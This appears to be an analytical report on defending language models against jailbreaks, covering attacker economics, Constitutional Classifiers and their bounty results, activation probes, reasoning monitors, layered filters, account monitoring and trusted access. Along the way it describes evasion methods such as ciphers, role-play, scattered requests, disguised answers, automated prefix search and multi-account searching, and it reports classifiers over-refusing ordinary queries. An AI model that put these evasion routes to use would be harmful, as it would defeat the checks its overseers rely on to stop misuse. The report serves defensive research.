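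Safeguards also do less to stop sophisticated attackers. The International AI Safety Report noted in late 2025 that such attackers could still get past safeguards about half the time with ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, a success rate of about 7% per attempt would produce that result.

### Why biology and cyber differ

The four premises fit biological misuse better than cyber misuse. A model can help someone plan an experiment, but a person still has to obtain materials, do the laboratory work and wait for the results. In a cyberattack, the model can do much of the work itself, check within seconds whether a step has worked, and try again if it hasn't.

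A novice in cyber therefore needs less skill to turn a jailbreak into harm. Skilled attackers also gain more, because they can run the same operation against many targets. A safeguard that stops only unskilled attackers does not reduce what skilled attackers gain.

Anterola and colleagues use a simple formula to compare such risks:

expected harm per year = N × P × h

N is the number of attacks attempted in a year, P is the chance that one succeeds, and h is the average harm when it does. A model can increase any of the three. The espionage group presumably used Claude mainly to increase N, while giving a novice expert advice on a biological weapon would mainly increase P.

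Cybercrime has a very large N and usually a modest h. In 2024 the FBI's complaints centre received 859,532 complaints, with reported losses of $16.6 billion, or about $19,000 per complaint. Estimates of worldwide losses are much higher. Anterola and colleagues start from about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. With so many incidents, researchers may be able to detect whether AI is making cybercrime worse.

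Biological attacks have a tiny N and, in the worst cases, an enormous h. When Anterola and colleagues applied their method to biology, they found too little evidence to support a numerical threshold. Pandemics caused by terrorists are too rare for a developer to measure a safeguard's effect by counting them, so the developer must estimate it from red-team results. A small error in the estimated chance of a rare disaster can outweigh everything else in the calculation.

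The share of attackers a safeguard stops can differ from the share of harm it prevents. If it stops 95% of the people who want to use a model for petty fraud, the remaining 5% probably do about 5% of the damage the whole group would have done. In biology, the few people patient enough to defeat a strong safeguard may also be the few patient enough to finish the laboratory work. If so, a developer could stop 95% of would-be attackers and still leave most of the danger.

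Legitimate and harmful cyber questions overlap, so developers also face pressure to block less in this field, where the argument for stopping only light attacks is least convincing.

### Are jailbroken answers worth having?

Attackers gain nothing from a jailbreak that leaves the model unable to help. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much accuracy models lose when jailbroken. They trained models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as maths problems, then jailbroke the models and checked whether the answers were still right. All the jailbreaks they tried got past the refusals in maths, but accuracy fell by as much as 92%.

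A loss that large would be a useful safeguard in itself. An attacker who got past the filters would receive mostly wrong answers, and a novice could not tell which ones were wrong. High reported attack success rates would then exaggerate the danger.

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, a May 2026 study by Anthropic researchers, found much smaller losses in accuracy on stronger models. The researchers applied 28 jailbreaks to scientific multiple-choice questions and compared each model's accuracy with and without them. For each combination of jailbreak and question set, they tried ten ways of asking and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the five Claude models, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy. Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% when it had the most time to think.

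The 92% figure is the worst case in one study and the 7.7% figure is an average in the other, so they are not directly comparable. The later study suggests why the results differ. Weaker models lost more performance, in part because they couldn't decode heavily disguised questions that stronger models could read. Losses were also larger on questions that needed a lot of reasoning than on those that needed recall. Across all models, the average loss was 21.8% on the set with the most reasoning and 12.0% on the set with the least. Both effects would be expected to increase losses when older models answer maths problems.

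An attacker could ask a weaker, less resistant model instead, but its answers may be worse. On all five question sets, jailbroken Opus 4.6 did better on average than Sonnet 4.5, an earlier and weaker model, without a jailbreak. So a jailbreak may be worth the effort even when it makes the model's answers somewhat worse.

The remaining loss of ability is larger for some attackers than for others. The researchers tested each jailbreak on 25 harmful biology requests and counted how often it got past Anthropic's filters. Most jailbreaks almost never got through. Some elaborate disguises succeeded on 52% to 92% of the requests but reduced the model's ability by roughly a third. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the automated search for a reusable prefix, got past the filters 92% to 100% of the time and reduced ability by less than 5%. An attacker with the resources to run that search, or with a copy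 of the prefix, therefore gets nearly the full model, while someone with a cruder method is blocked or gets worse answers.

Jailbreaks may reduce a model's performance more on long tasks. In a preliminary test on a many-step task, a selection of the jailbreaks cut the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training by an average of 40%, possibly because small errors build up over many steps. If so, the loss would protect more against long cyber operations than against single questions about biology. But OpenAI found almost no loss when it tested its best universal jailbreak on long cybersecurity tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol, so developers can't count on this protection.

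The Anthropic researchers advise developers not to rely on a meaningful loss of capability when they argue that a model is safe. The advice seems sound, and it goes against the company's interest, since a large loss would have made its safeguards look better. The multiple-choice tests don't measure whether a novice could use the answers.

### From red-team hours to a risk estimate

Clymer and colleagues' safety case, an argument that a system is safe enough to deploy, shows how a developer might connect attack effort to real-world risk. In their example, the developer first pays a red team to get harmful requests answered despite the safeguards. The red team records how much effort this takes, including replacing banned accounts. These records are used to estimate how long an attacker would need to get a given number of answers.

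The developer then puts this estimate into what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model. The model needs several other inputs, which the developer gets from experts and whatever data exist:

- how many people try to cause the harm in a year
- how long they are prepared to work on it
- how likely they are to succeed after a given amount of work
- how much harm a success would do

With these inputs, the developer can estimate the expected harm when attackers have no AI model, when they have the model without safeguards, and when they have it with safeguards. The model without safeguards saves attackers time and so raises their chance of success, while safeguards reduce the time saved. The risk that the deployed model adds is the expected harm with the safeguarded model minus the expected harm with no AI model. If that risk stays below a limit the developer set in advance, the safeguards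 are good enough.

Suppose a project would take a novice 1,000 hours alone and 700 with unrestricted help from a model. If getting past the safeguards takes 50 hours, the novice still saves 250 hours. If it takes 400, the novice would finish sooner without the model.

The comparison makes an expert time of seven hours look less impressive. The attackers in Clymer and colleagues' example spend more than two weeks, or 80 working hours, and they need to find a universal jailbreak only once. Seven hours would hardly discourage them if they were as skilled as the red team, so the safeguard works mainly because they are less skilled. If a novice took 20 times as long as an expert, seven hours would become 140, or three and a half working weeks, and many would give up or never succeed. The multiplier of 20 is invented, and the real one is among the most important unknowns in the calculation.

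The developer can update the estimate after release. If someone reports a jailbreak that takes less effort than expected, it can rerun the calculation with the new figure and check whether the risk is still acceptable. Reports from a bounty programme therefore help the developer track how well the safeguards work, as well as find what needs repair.

The weak point is the quality of the inputs. Anterola and colleagues, whose cyber model is similar, say their evidence is strongest on the total harm from cybercrime and weakest on how much an AI model's release conditions change that harm. They represent those conditions with a single multiplier, set at 1 for a model that anyone can use through the developer's service, lower for restricted access and potentially higher for open weights. They chose these values themselves, for illustration. A safety case uses red-team results to estimate this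 effect, but the estimate still depends on guesses about how real attackers behave.

### A worked example

As a hypothetical example, suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a model in a given year. When the safeguards resist, 900 people give up within ten minutes, another 90 give up between ten minutes and seven hours, and the last ten keep going beyond seven hours. For simplicity, assume that everyone needs the same time to find a jailbreak and that anyone who persists that long finds one.

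Of 1,000 would-be misusers, a safeguard that takes ten minutes to break lets 100 through (stopping 90%), and one that takes seven hours lets ten through (stopping 99%). Measured by the share of misusers stopped, the weaker safeguard provides most of the protection, and 42 times as much resistance adds only nine percentage points.

But people who persist are probably more dangerous. Suppose that, with the model's help, each of the 900 who give up early would have a 0.1% chance of carrying out a serious attack, each of the 90 a 1% chance, and each of the last ten a 10% chance. Without safeguards, the expected number of attacks would be 0.9 + 0.9 + 1.0 = 2.8.

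| Situation | People with a working jailbreak | Expected attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 1,000 (none needed) | 2.8 |
| Ten-minute safeguard | 100 | 1.9 |
| Seven-hour safeguard | 10 | 1.0 |
| Seven-hour safeguard, jailbreak shared with 5% of the others | about 60 | 1.1 |
| Seven-hour safeguard, jailbreak shared with half of the others | 505 | 1.9 |
| Seven-hour safeguard, jailbreak shared with everyone | 1,000 | 2.8 |

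The ten-minute safeguard stops 90% of the people but prevents only about a third of the expected attacks, while the seven-hour safeguard stops 99% and prevents about two-thirds.

How much of the model's added risk these safeguards remove depends on what the last ten could have done without the model. If they are skilled and would have had the same 10% chance anyway, their 1.0 expected attacks don't count as added risk. If the other 990 could have done nothing without the model, it then adds 1.8 expected attacks without safeguards, 0.9 with the ten-minute safeguard and none with the seven-hour one. But if the last ten depend on the model as much as everyone else, the seven-hour safeguard leaves more than a third of the added risk in place, even though its score in hours is the same.

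Now suppose one of the ten shares the jailbreak, and it takes a minute to use. If it reaches half of the other 990 before the developer blocks it, the expected number of attacks rises from 1.0 to 1.9, the same as with the ten-minute safeguard, even though the red team's measurement of seven hours was correct. If the developer blocks it when only 5% have received it, the expected number rises only to about 1.1.

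## Which defences stop which attackers

The developer in that example could reduce the expected number of attacks by making a jailbreak take longer to find, or by blocking it before it spread far. Most defences do one of these, while identity checks limit who can try. Which defence is worth adopting depends on the kind of effort the likely attackers are short of.

### Refusal training and the instruction hierarchy

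Developers teach a model to refuse by training it on harmful requests and rewarding it for declining. On the leading models, this stops nearly everyone who asks plainly. Attackers then have to disguise their requests, so refusal training mainly raises the skill needed for an attack.

Refusal training does much less against skilled attackers. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) took a sample of prompts that red-teamers had written against a protected version of Claude and ran them on models with fewer safeguards. The prompts succeeded 16% of the time on a model with no refusal training and 14% of the time on the normally trained one, so refusal training stopped only about one in eight of the prompts that would otherwise have worked. The first figure is low probably because many testers had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the filters, so even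 a model that never refused gave them little useful information.

Instruction-hierarchy training, a related defence, teaches a model to put the developer's instructions above the user's. Timm and colleagues recommend it to stop users from switching off safety behaviour, giving the model a new role or authorising restricted content from inside a prompt. They also suggest training the model to reason about conflicting instructions before it acts. Such training should help against personas and false claims of authority, which are common in copied prompts. It probably helps less when a request is so well disguised that the model doesn't detect a conflict.

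### How Constitutional Classifiers work

The best-documented filters are Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. The "constitution" is a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For example, it permits explaining high-school chemistry but forbids explaining how to purify restricted chemicals.

Anthropic's researchers use the list to generate training data. A model without refusal training writes questions and answers for each category. The researchers then have these examples translated, paraphrased and rewritten in the style of known jailbreaks. Another model invents new attacks from descriptions of old techniques. The researchers also add a large pool of harmless queries from contractors so the classifiers learn what to let through. When a new threat appears, the team can edit the list and generate new data without waiting for real examples.

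The first generation used two classifiers. One read the request, and its training included attempts to agree on a code for the answer. The other scored the answer while the model was still writing it, so the service could cut the answer off partway. After each token, this output classifier estimated the probability that the whole answer would turn out to be harmful. By the last quarter of training, its estimate after t tokens was the highest it had reached so far:

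p(t) = max σ(z(τ)), over all τ up to t

Here z(τ) is the raw score after τ tokens, and σ converts it to a probability. The maximum can't fall as more tokens arrive, which suits a service that can't take back a decision to stop.

### Thousands of hours of bounty hunting

Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes. They chose 405 people from 800 applicants, and 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and were blocked at least three times. The participants knew how the system was built. They had ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got all ten answered. An answer counted if its score for detail was at least half that of an unprotected model's answer.

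Anthropic usually describes the effort as more than 3,000 hours, which is the low end of an estimate from usage logs. The estimate has a mean of 4,720 hours and a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The researchers calibrated it on the hours participants reported, so it may be too high.

None of the 113 reports got all ten questions answered, and nine got more than six answered. When answers had to be as detailed as an unprotected model's, no report got more than five, and the most successful participant reached six by combining several reports.

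The best reports mostly exploited the grading. Some participants reworded a question until it was nearly innocent, and others got answers that scored points by being very long. Only four reports succeeded on the hardest question, while more than 30 succeeded on the easiest, so a different set of ten questions might have led to a different verdict. One report seemed to show a universal jailbreak until the team traced its success to a bug that let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had flagged the answer.

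The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that the bounty required a single universal jailbreak, because one that worked on only some of the questions would still expose worrying gaps. Such a partial jailbreak would help an expert more than a novice. If the chance of getting each detailed answer is 60%, a novice who needs ten will get them all about 0.6% of the time (0.6¹⁰), while an expert who needs only one of them will get it 60% of the time.

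On the sample of red-team prompts, adding the input classifier cut the success rate from 14% to 2%, and adding the output classifier cut it to 0.5%. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for a real product.

### A usable version and a public challenge

The researchers then built cheaper classifiers from a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, with a much longer list of permitted content and a focus on chemical weapons. They tested these on prepared attacks that used techniques left out of the training data. The classifiers cut the attack success rate from 86% with refusal training alone to 4.4%, but raised computing costs by 23.7%. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The increase was more noticeable on questions about chemistry.

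Those attacks were fixed, so Anthropic also let the public attack the system from 3 to 10 February 2025, with eight questions to get answered. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people took part, with more than 300,000 chat interactions and about 3,700 hours of work. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did in the last two, and Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak and another had a borderline case. The four shared $55,000. Successful techniques included ciphers, role-play and innocent substitutes for telltale words. (Anthropic's later summary places the universal jailbreak in the bounty programme, but the account from the time places it in this public challenge.)

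Anthropic points out that participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker might have to try out the instructions to learn that. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could normally have investigated users who kept triggering them and updated the system. Both differences made the challenge easier than a real attack. Even so, adaptive attacks broke the system within a week, although it had blocked more than 95% of prepared ones. The person who broke it could then get every question answered.

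### What the 2026 version changed

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses two weaknesses that further testing exposed. Attackers could scatter a request across harmless-looking material so that the input classifier missed it. They could also get disguised answers that made sense only alongside the question, which the output classifier never saw. Such attacks make the model less capable. Two of them cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on graduate-level science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49.0%. The gap between the two worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy even less.

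The first change was an "exchange classifier", which judges the answer together with the request. It roughly halved the rate at which testers found serious weaknesses but cost 50% more to run than the older pair of classifiers.

They made up for that extra compute with a cascade, in which a small classifier checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a better classifier. The small classifier can be oversensitive, because a false alarm leads only to a second check, not a refusal.

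The last change was to replace the cheap classifier with a linear probe, a small calculation on the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text:

p = σ(w · a + b)

The list a holds the model's internal numbers, called activations, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. The model already computes the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. In the researchers' example, a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

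The training method averages the probe's score over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one odd word can't trigger it. It also gives the most weight to the places where the probe's harm score is highest. This lets the probe give a low score to the harmless opening of a harmful exchange and raise the alarm only when the content becomes harmful.

Anthropic argues that probes are hard to fool because they read a model's internal state, which an attacker can influence much less easily than what the model writes. An attacker with black-box access also never sees the probe's score. In the finished system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier, and the final score combines both of their scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe's.

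| System | Running cost, first generation = 100 | Ordinary queries refused | Red-team queries | High-risk finds | Finds per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-generation design | 100 | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 |
| Two-stage cascade | 28 | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 |

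Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found no universal jailbreak. They found one high-risk attack, which took 30 hours to find. An attack counted as high-risk if it got more than five of eight questions answered with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

The savings are large and well measured. The gain in robustness is less certain because it rests on so few finds. If the final system were no stronger than the first-generation design, testers would have made 3.7 finds on average in 198,000 queries, with about a 12% chance of making one or none. The gain is also uncertain because the bounty's questions and rewards changed between systems.

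Whether a universal jailbreak is found depends partly on who looks for it. Bounty hunters did not find one for the two-stage cascade, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### Monitoring the model's reasoning

Many newer models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and a developer can screen that text too. Timm and colleagues recommend this especially against disguised answers. A model that replies in code may still work out the content in plain language first. The reasoning also doesn't have to follow the user's instructions about style, so the attacker has less control over it than over the answer.

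Monitoring the model's reasoning makes little difference against a novice, whose attempts ordinary filters should usually catch. It helps most against a skilled attacker who has found a way to disguise harmful output from the filter. It can fail if the model doesn't spell out the harmful content while reasoning. Training the model to satisfy the monitor may also make its reasoning less revealing.

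### Why layers multiply, and when they don't

Suppose a system has three layers and each misses 10% of attacks. If they fail independently, an attack gets past all three 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), and an attacker needs about 1,000 tries on average.

Now suppose that 2% of attacks use a disguise that no layer can detect. Each layer still misses 10% of attacks overall, so testing each layer separately would give the same results. But the disguised 2% always get through, and the share of attacks that pass all three layers rises to about 2.05%. An attacker now needs about 49 tries on average, but one who works out what the disguised attacks have in common can succeed every time.

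If the service shows which layer blocked a request, an attacker may be able to get past the layers one at a time. With three layers and a one-in-ten chance of passing each, that takes about 30 tries instead of 1,000. A developer can partly prevent this by returning the same refusal whichever layer blocked the request.

Two classifiers built from similar models on the same data tend to miss the same attacks. Cunningham and colleagues measured this by comparing how different classifiers ranked red-team exchanges. The rankings of two external classifiers agreed more closely than those of the probe and an external classifier. So combining the probe with an external classifier protected better than combining two external classifiers, even though the second pair used more compute.

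### Testing combinations of defences

In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (September 2026), Luo and Han compared combinations of defences more widely. They started with 19 attacks and 15 defences. Each defence screened the request, rewrote it or screened the answer. Each attack was a single message from someone with black-box access.

To make the comparison fair, the researchers gave each family of attacks a fixed budget of 5 to 80 queries per harmful request and counted a request as broken if any query worked. They picked five attacks that did well against undefended models, dropped the defences that harmed ordinary answers most, and tested the rest alone and together. The table shows the three combinations they recommend, with the average percentage reduction in the five attacks' success rates in the second column.

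| Priority | Reduction in attack success | Change in answer quality | Added delay | Size of the added models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 97.4% | −9.2% | 2.16 seconds | 43 billion parameters |
| Usefulness | 94.6% | −7.8% | 0.48 seconds | 35 billion parameters |
| Low memory use | 86.7% | −9.6% | none | 7 billion parameters |

No defence did best on every measure. Screening worked much better than rewriting the request, which never reduced attack success by more than about 30%.

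The results also show that models screening answers tend to fail on the same attacks. The four that did so reduced attack success by 67.0%, 70.8%, 15.8% and 67.2% on their own. If their failures were independent, all four together would leave about 2.7% of the original success rate. They left 12.4%, more than four times as much. The combination for usefulness also has four screening models, but puts two before the answer and two after it. It left 5.4%, compared with about 2.9% if the two pairs had failed independently. These comparisons are rough because they multiply averages across different attacks, but they suggest that placing checks at different points works better than stacking similar checks at one.

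The three combinations still reduced attack success by 85% to 100% on two newer small models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The two larger combinations rejected 7% to 8% of 250 harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones, while the smallest rejected 1.2%.

The study provides little evidence about expert attacks. Luo and Han chose the attacks for their success on undefended models, so they may have missed attacks that target particular defences, and they didn't test multi-turn attacks. They also left out the strongest commercial models, partly because the attacks almost never worked on them in early trials. A small company that runs its own model could use the results to choose filters, but shouldn't expect a 97% reduction against someone who studies those filters. The published defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had looked just as good against fixed attacks.

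### Catching the search

An adaptive attacker may send many failed attempts before one works. In Anthropic's tests, red-teamers collectively sent between about 53,000 and 198,000 queries for each high-risk finding. Hundreds of blocked queries from the same account don't look like a student's clumsy questions, even if any one of them might. OpenAI says it runs automated systems on GPT-5.6 that look across conversations for unsafe patterns that no single moment would reveal.

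A developer needs such patterns because a single flag is weak evidence of misuse. Suppose 100 of ten million exchanges are harmful, and a classifier catches 95 of them but also wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest, or about 5,000. About 98% of its flags will then be mistakes. It may still be reasonable to block a flagged exchange, but not to ban the user for it.

Repeated flags are much stronger evidence. At that error rate, an ordinary user with 1,000 exchanges a month gets a false flag about once every two months. If the errors are independent, the chance of ten or more in one month is less than one in a billion. An attacker whose queries trigger the classifier half the time reaches ten flags after about 20 queries. In practice, false flags cluster on people such as toxicologists and security researchers, so someone should review an account before closing it.

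Rate limits, which cap how many queries an account can send in a given time, also slow the search. At 100 queries a day, 53,000 queries would take one account almost a year and a half. But many businesses legitimately send thousands of queries a day, so a cap on flagged queries disrupts them less than a cap on all queries.

Attackers have three ways round account monitoring. They can spread the search over many accounts. If each account lasts 20 queries, a search of 53,000 queries needs about 2,650 accounts. That is expensive but possible for a well-funded group, unless the developer links the accounts through shared payment details or similar prompts. Attackers can also practise on another model, ideally one on their own computer, and send only their best candidates to the real target. This works only to the extent that attacks developed on the practice model also work on the target. The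 third way is to start with a working jailbreak, which leaves hardly any need to search, so an attacker with eight questions may need only eight queries and trigger no flags.

Account monitoring works best against people who search for new jailbreaks and worst against people who copy existing ones. Refusal training is more useful against a novice with an old prompt than against an expert.

### Patches and bounties

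Rapid patching covers part of that gap by stopping copied jailbreaks from working. OpenAI describes a cycle in which its staff reproduce a reported jailbreak, fix it and test again. Developers using Constitutional Classifiers can add the new kind of attack to the training data and retrain the classifiers. Timm and colleagues advise turning each jailbreak into a reusable template and testing it in combination with others.

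After a patch, the attacker has to find a new jailbreak. Suppose each jailbreak takes 30 hours to find and an attacker needs the model's help for ten weeks. If the developer never discovers the first jailbreak, the attacker spends only 30 hours searching. If the developer patches each one a week after the attacker starts using it, the attacker needs ten jailbreaks and spends 300 hours. Patching doesn't help against a jailbreak that an expert team keeps private and uses too rarely for anyone to notice.

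Bounties let the developer learn of jailbreaks before they spread, and bring in people with ideas its own staff lack. They make finding a jailbreak harder for everyone who would have found the same weakness, but how much harder depends on whom the money attracts. Anthropic's original programme paid out $95,000, or about $20 for each estimated hour of work, and the public challenge paid about $15 an hour. Both rates are well below what security specialists usually charge. Sharma and colleagues accept that participants might have found stronger attacks with a larger incentive, since payouts began at answers with half the detail an unprotected model would give. An expert team that plans to use or sell a jailbreak may have more reason to keep looking.

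### Identity checks and trusted access

Trusted access means giving a model's riskier abilities only to people the developer has vetted. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two levels of access for people who defend computer systems. The lower level, Daybreak Blue, gives them GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters that screen cybersecurity requests for ordinary users. The higher level, Daybreak Red, gives them GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less and to do specialised security work. OpenAI controls both through identity checks, monitoring, limits on permitted uses and signed legal statements. Since 1 September 2026 it has also required individual users to log in with a hardware security key.

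On OpenAI's own set of advanced security requests, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with normal access and 2.0% with Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% with Red access. Removing the filters for Blue access made almost no difference, so Sol's own refusals must have blocked nearly all of these requests. This finding applies to requests without a jailbreak, as these apparently were. Someone who can get past the refusals faces fewer obstacles with a Blue account than with an ordinary one.

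Trusted access requires an attacker to get an approved account instead of finding a jailbreak. A novice with no professional record will find that hard. Prompting skill doesn't help a skilled jailbreaker, who would have to deceive the reviewers or steal an account, and the hardware keys make theft more difficult. A state agency may be able to set up a convincing company or recruit someone who already has access. The defence does nothing if an open-weight model has the same abilities.

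Filters strict enough to stop attackers also block some legitimate security work, as OpenAI acknowledges. If researchers have another way to do that work, the developer can put stricter filters on public accounts.

### Cheap attacks first, or experts from the start?

Developers have limited staff and can annoy their customers only so much, so they have to decide which defences to build first. FAR.AI's minimal standard reflects one view, that every developer should start by blocking known, low-effort attacks. This stops the largest number of people while demanding fairly little of staff and customers.

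The opposing view is that developers should build for adaptive experts from the start, since defences fitted to known attacks often fail against new ones and novices can copy what experts find. Strong safeguards also take time to build, so a developer who waits for expert attacks before starting will not have them ready when those attacks come. Timm and colleagues think the strongest safeguards they tested came from more than a year of repeated improvement. Anthropic had deployed its classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI had deployed a layered system with ChatGPT Agent that July.

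Much of the burden of either choice falls on legitimate users. In ten million harmless exchanges, Anthropic's prototype would have refused about 4.4 million. An added refusal rate of 0.38% would mean about 38,000 extra refusals, and the 2026 system's rate of 0.05% would mean about 5,000 refusals. These figures come from different tests and topics, but the fall is too large for those differences to explain. Anthropic made the system robust first and reduced refusals afterwards, which supports defending against experts early. But customers never had to use the prototype. A developer that had released it would probably have lost most of its users.

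OpenAI says that its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models. These safeguards also disrupt innocent users, so OpenAI lets people retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. This allows most ordinary work to continue without giving attackers the abilities they would most want.

The better choice depends on the subject. In biology, strict filters inconvenience few legitimate users, so developers lose little by building defences against expert attackers early, and may prevent a great deal of harm. In cybersecurity, strict filters block far more legitimate work, so it makes more sense to stop low-effort attacks on the public model, watch accounts for signs that someone is searching for a jailbreak, and restrict the riskiest abilities to users with trusted access. In both fields, a developer should test against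 adaptive attackers from the beginning, even if it can't yet stop them.

The table below gives a judgement, based on this evidence, of how much each defence adds against three kinds of attacker. It assumes a closed model, because none of these defences holds back someone who has downloaded the weights.

| Defence | Effort it mainly raises | Novice with a copied prompt | Skilled person with an ordinary account | Well-funded expert team |
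|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training and instruction hierarchy | Skill | Strong against plain requests and old prompts | Weak | Weak |
| Input and output classifiers | Skill and number of queries | Strong, until a working jailbreak spreads | Moderate to strong | Moderate, by adding hours of work |
| Probes on activations | Skill and knowledge of the safeguards | Strong | Strong when combined with classifiers | Moderate |
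| Monitoring of reasoning | Skill at disguising content | Adds little to the filters | Moderate | Uncertain |
| Rate limits and account bans | Accounts, money and time | Weak if the copied jailbreak works at once | Strong against random search, weaker against someone who needs few tries | Weak to moderate, since the team can buy accounts |
| Rapid patching | Repeated finding cost | Strong once the developer knows the jailbreak | Moderate | Weak against a jailbreak the team keeps private |
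| Bug bounties | Finding cost | Moderate, by removing jailbreaks before they spread | Moderate | Weak against new methods |
| Identity checks and trusted access | Deception, money and legal risk | Strong | Strong unless the person steals an account | Moderate, since the team may use a front company or an insider |
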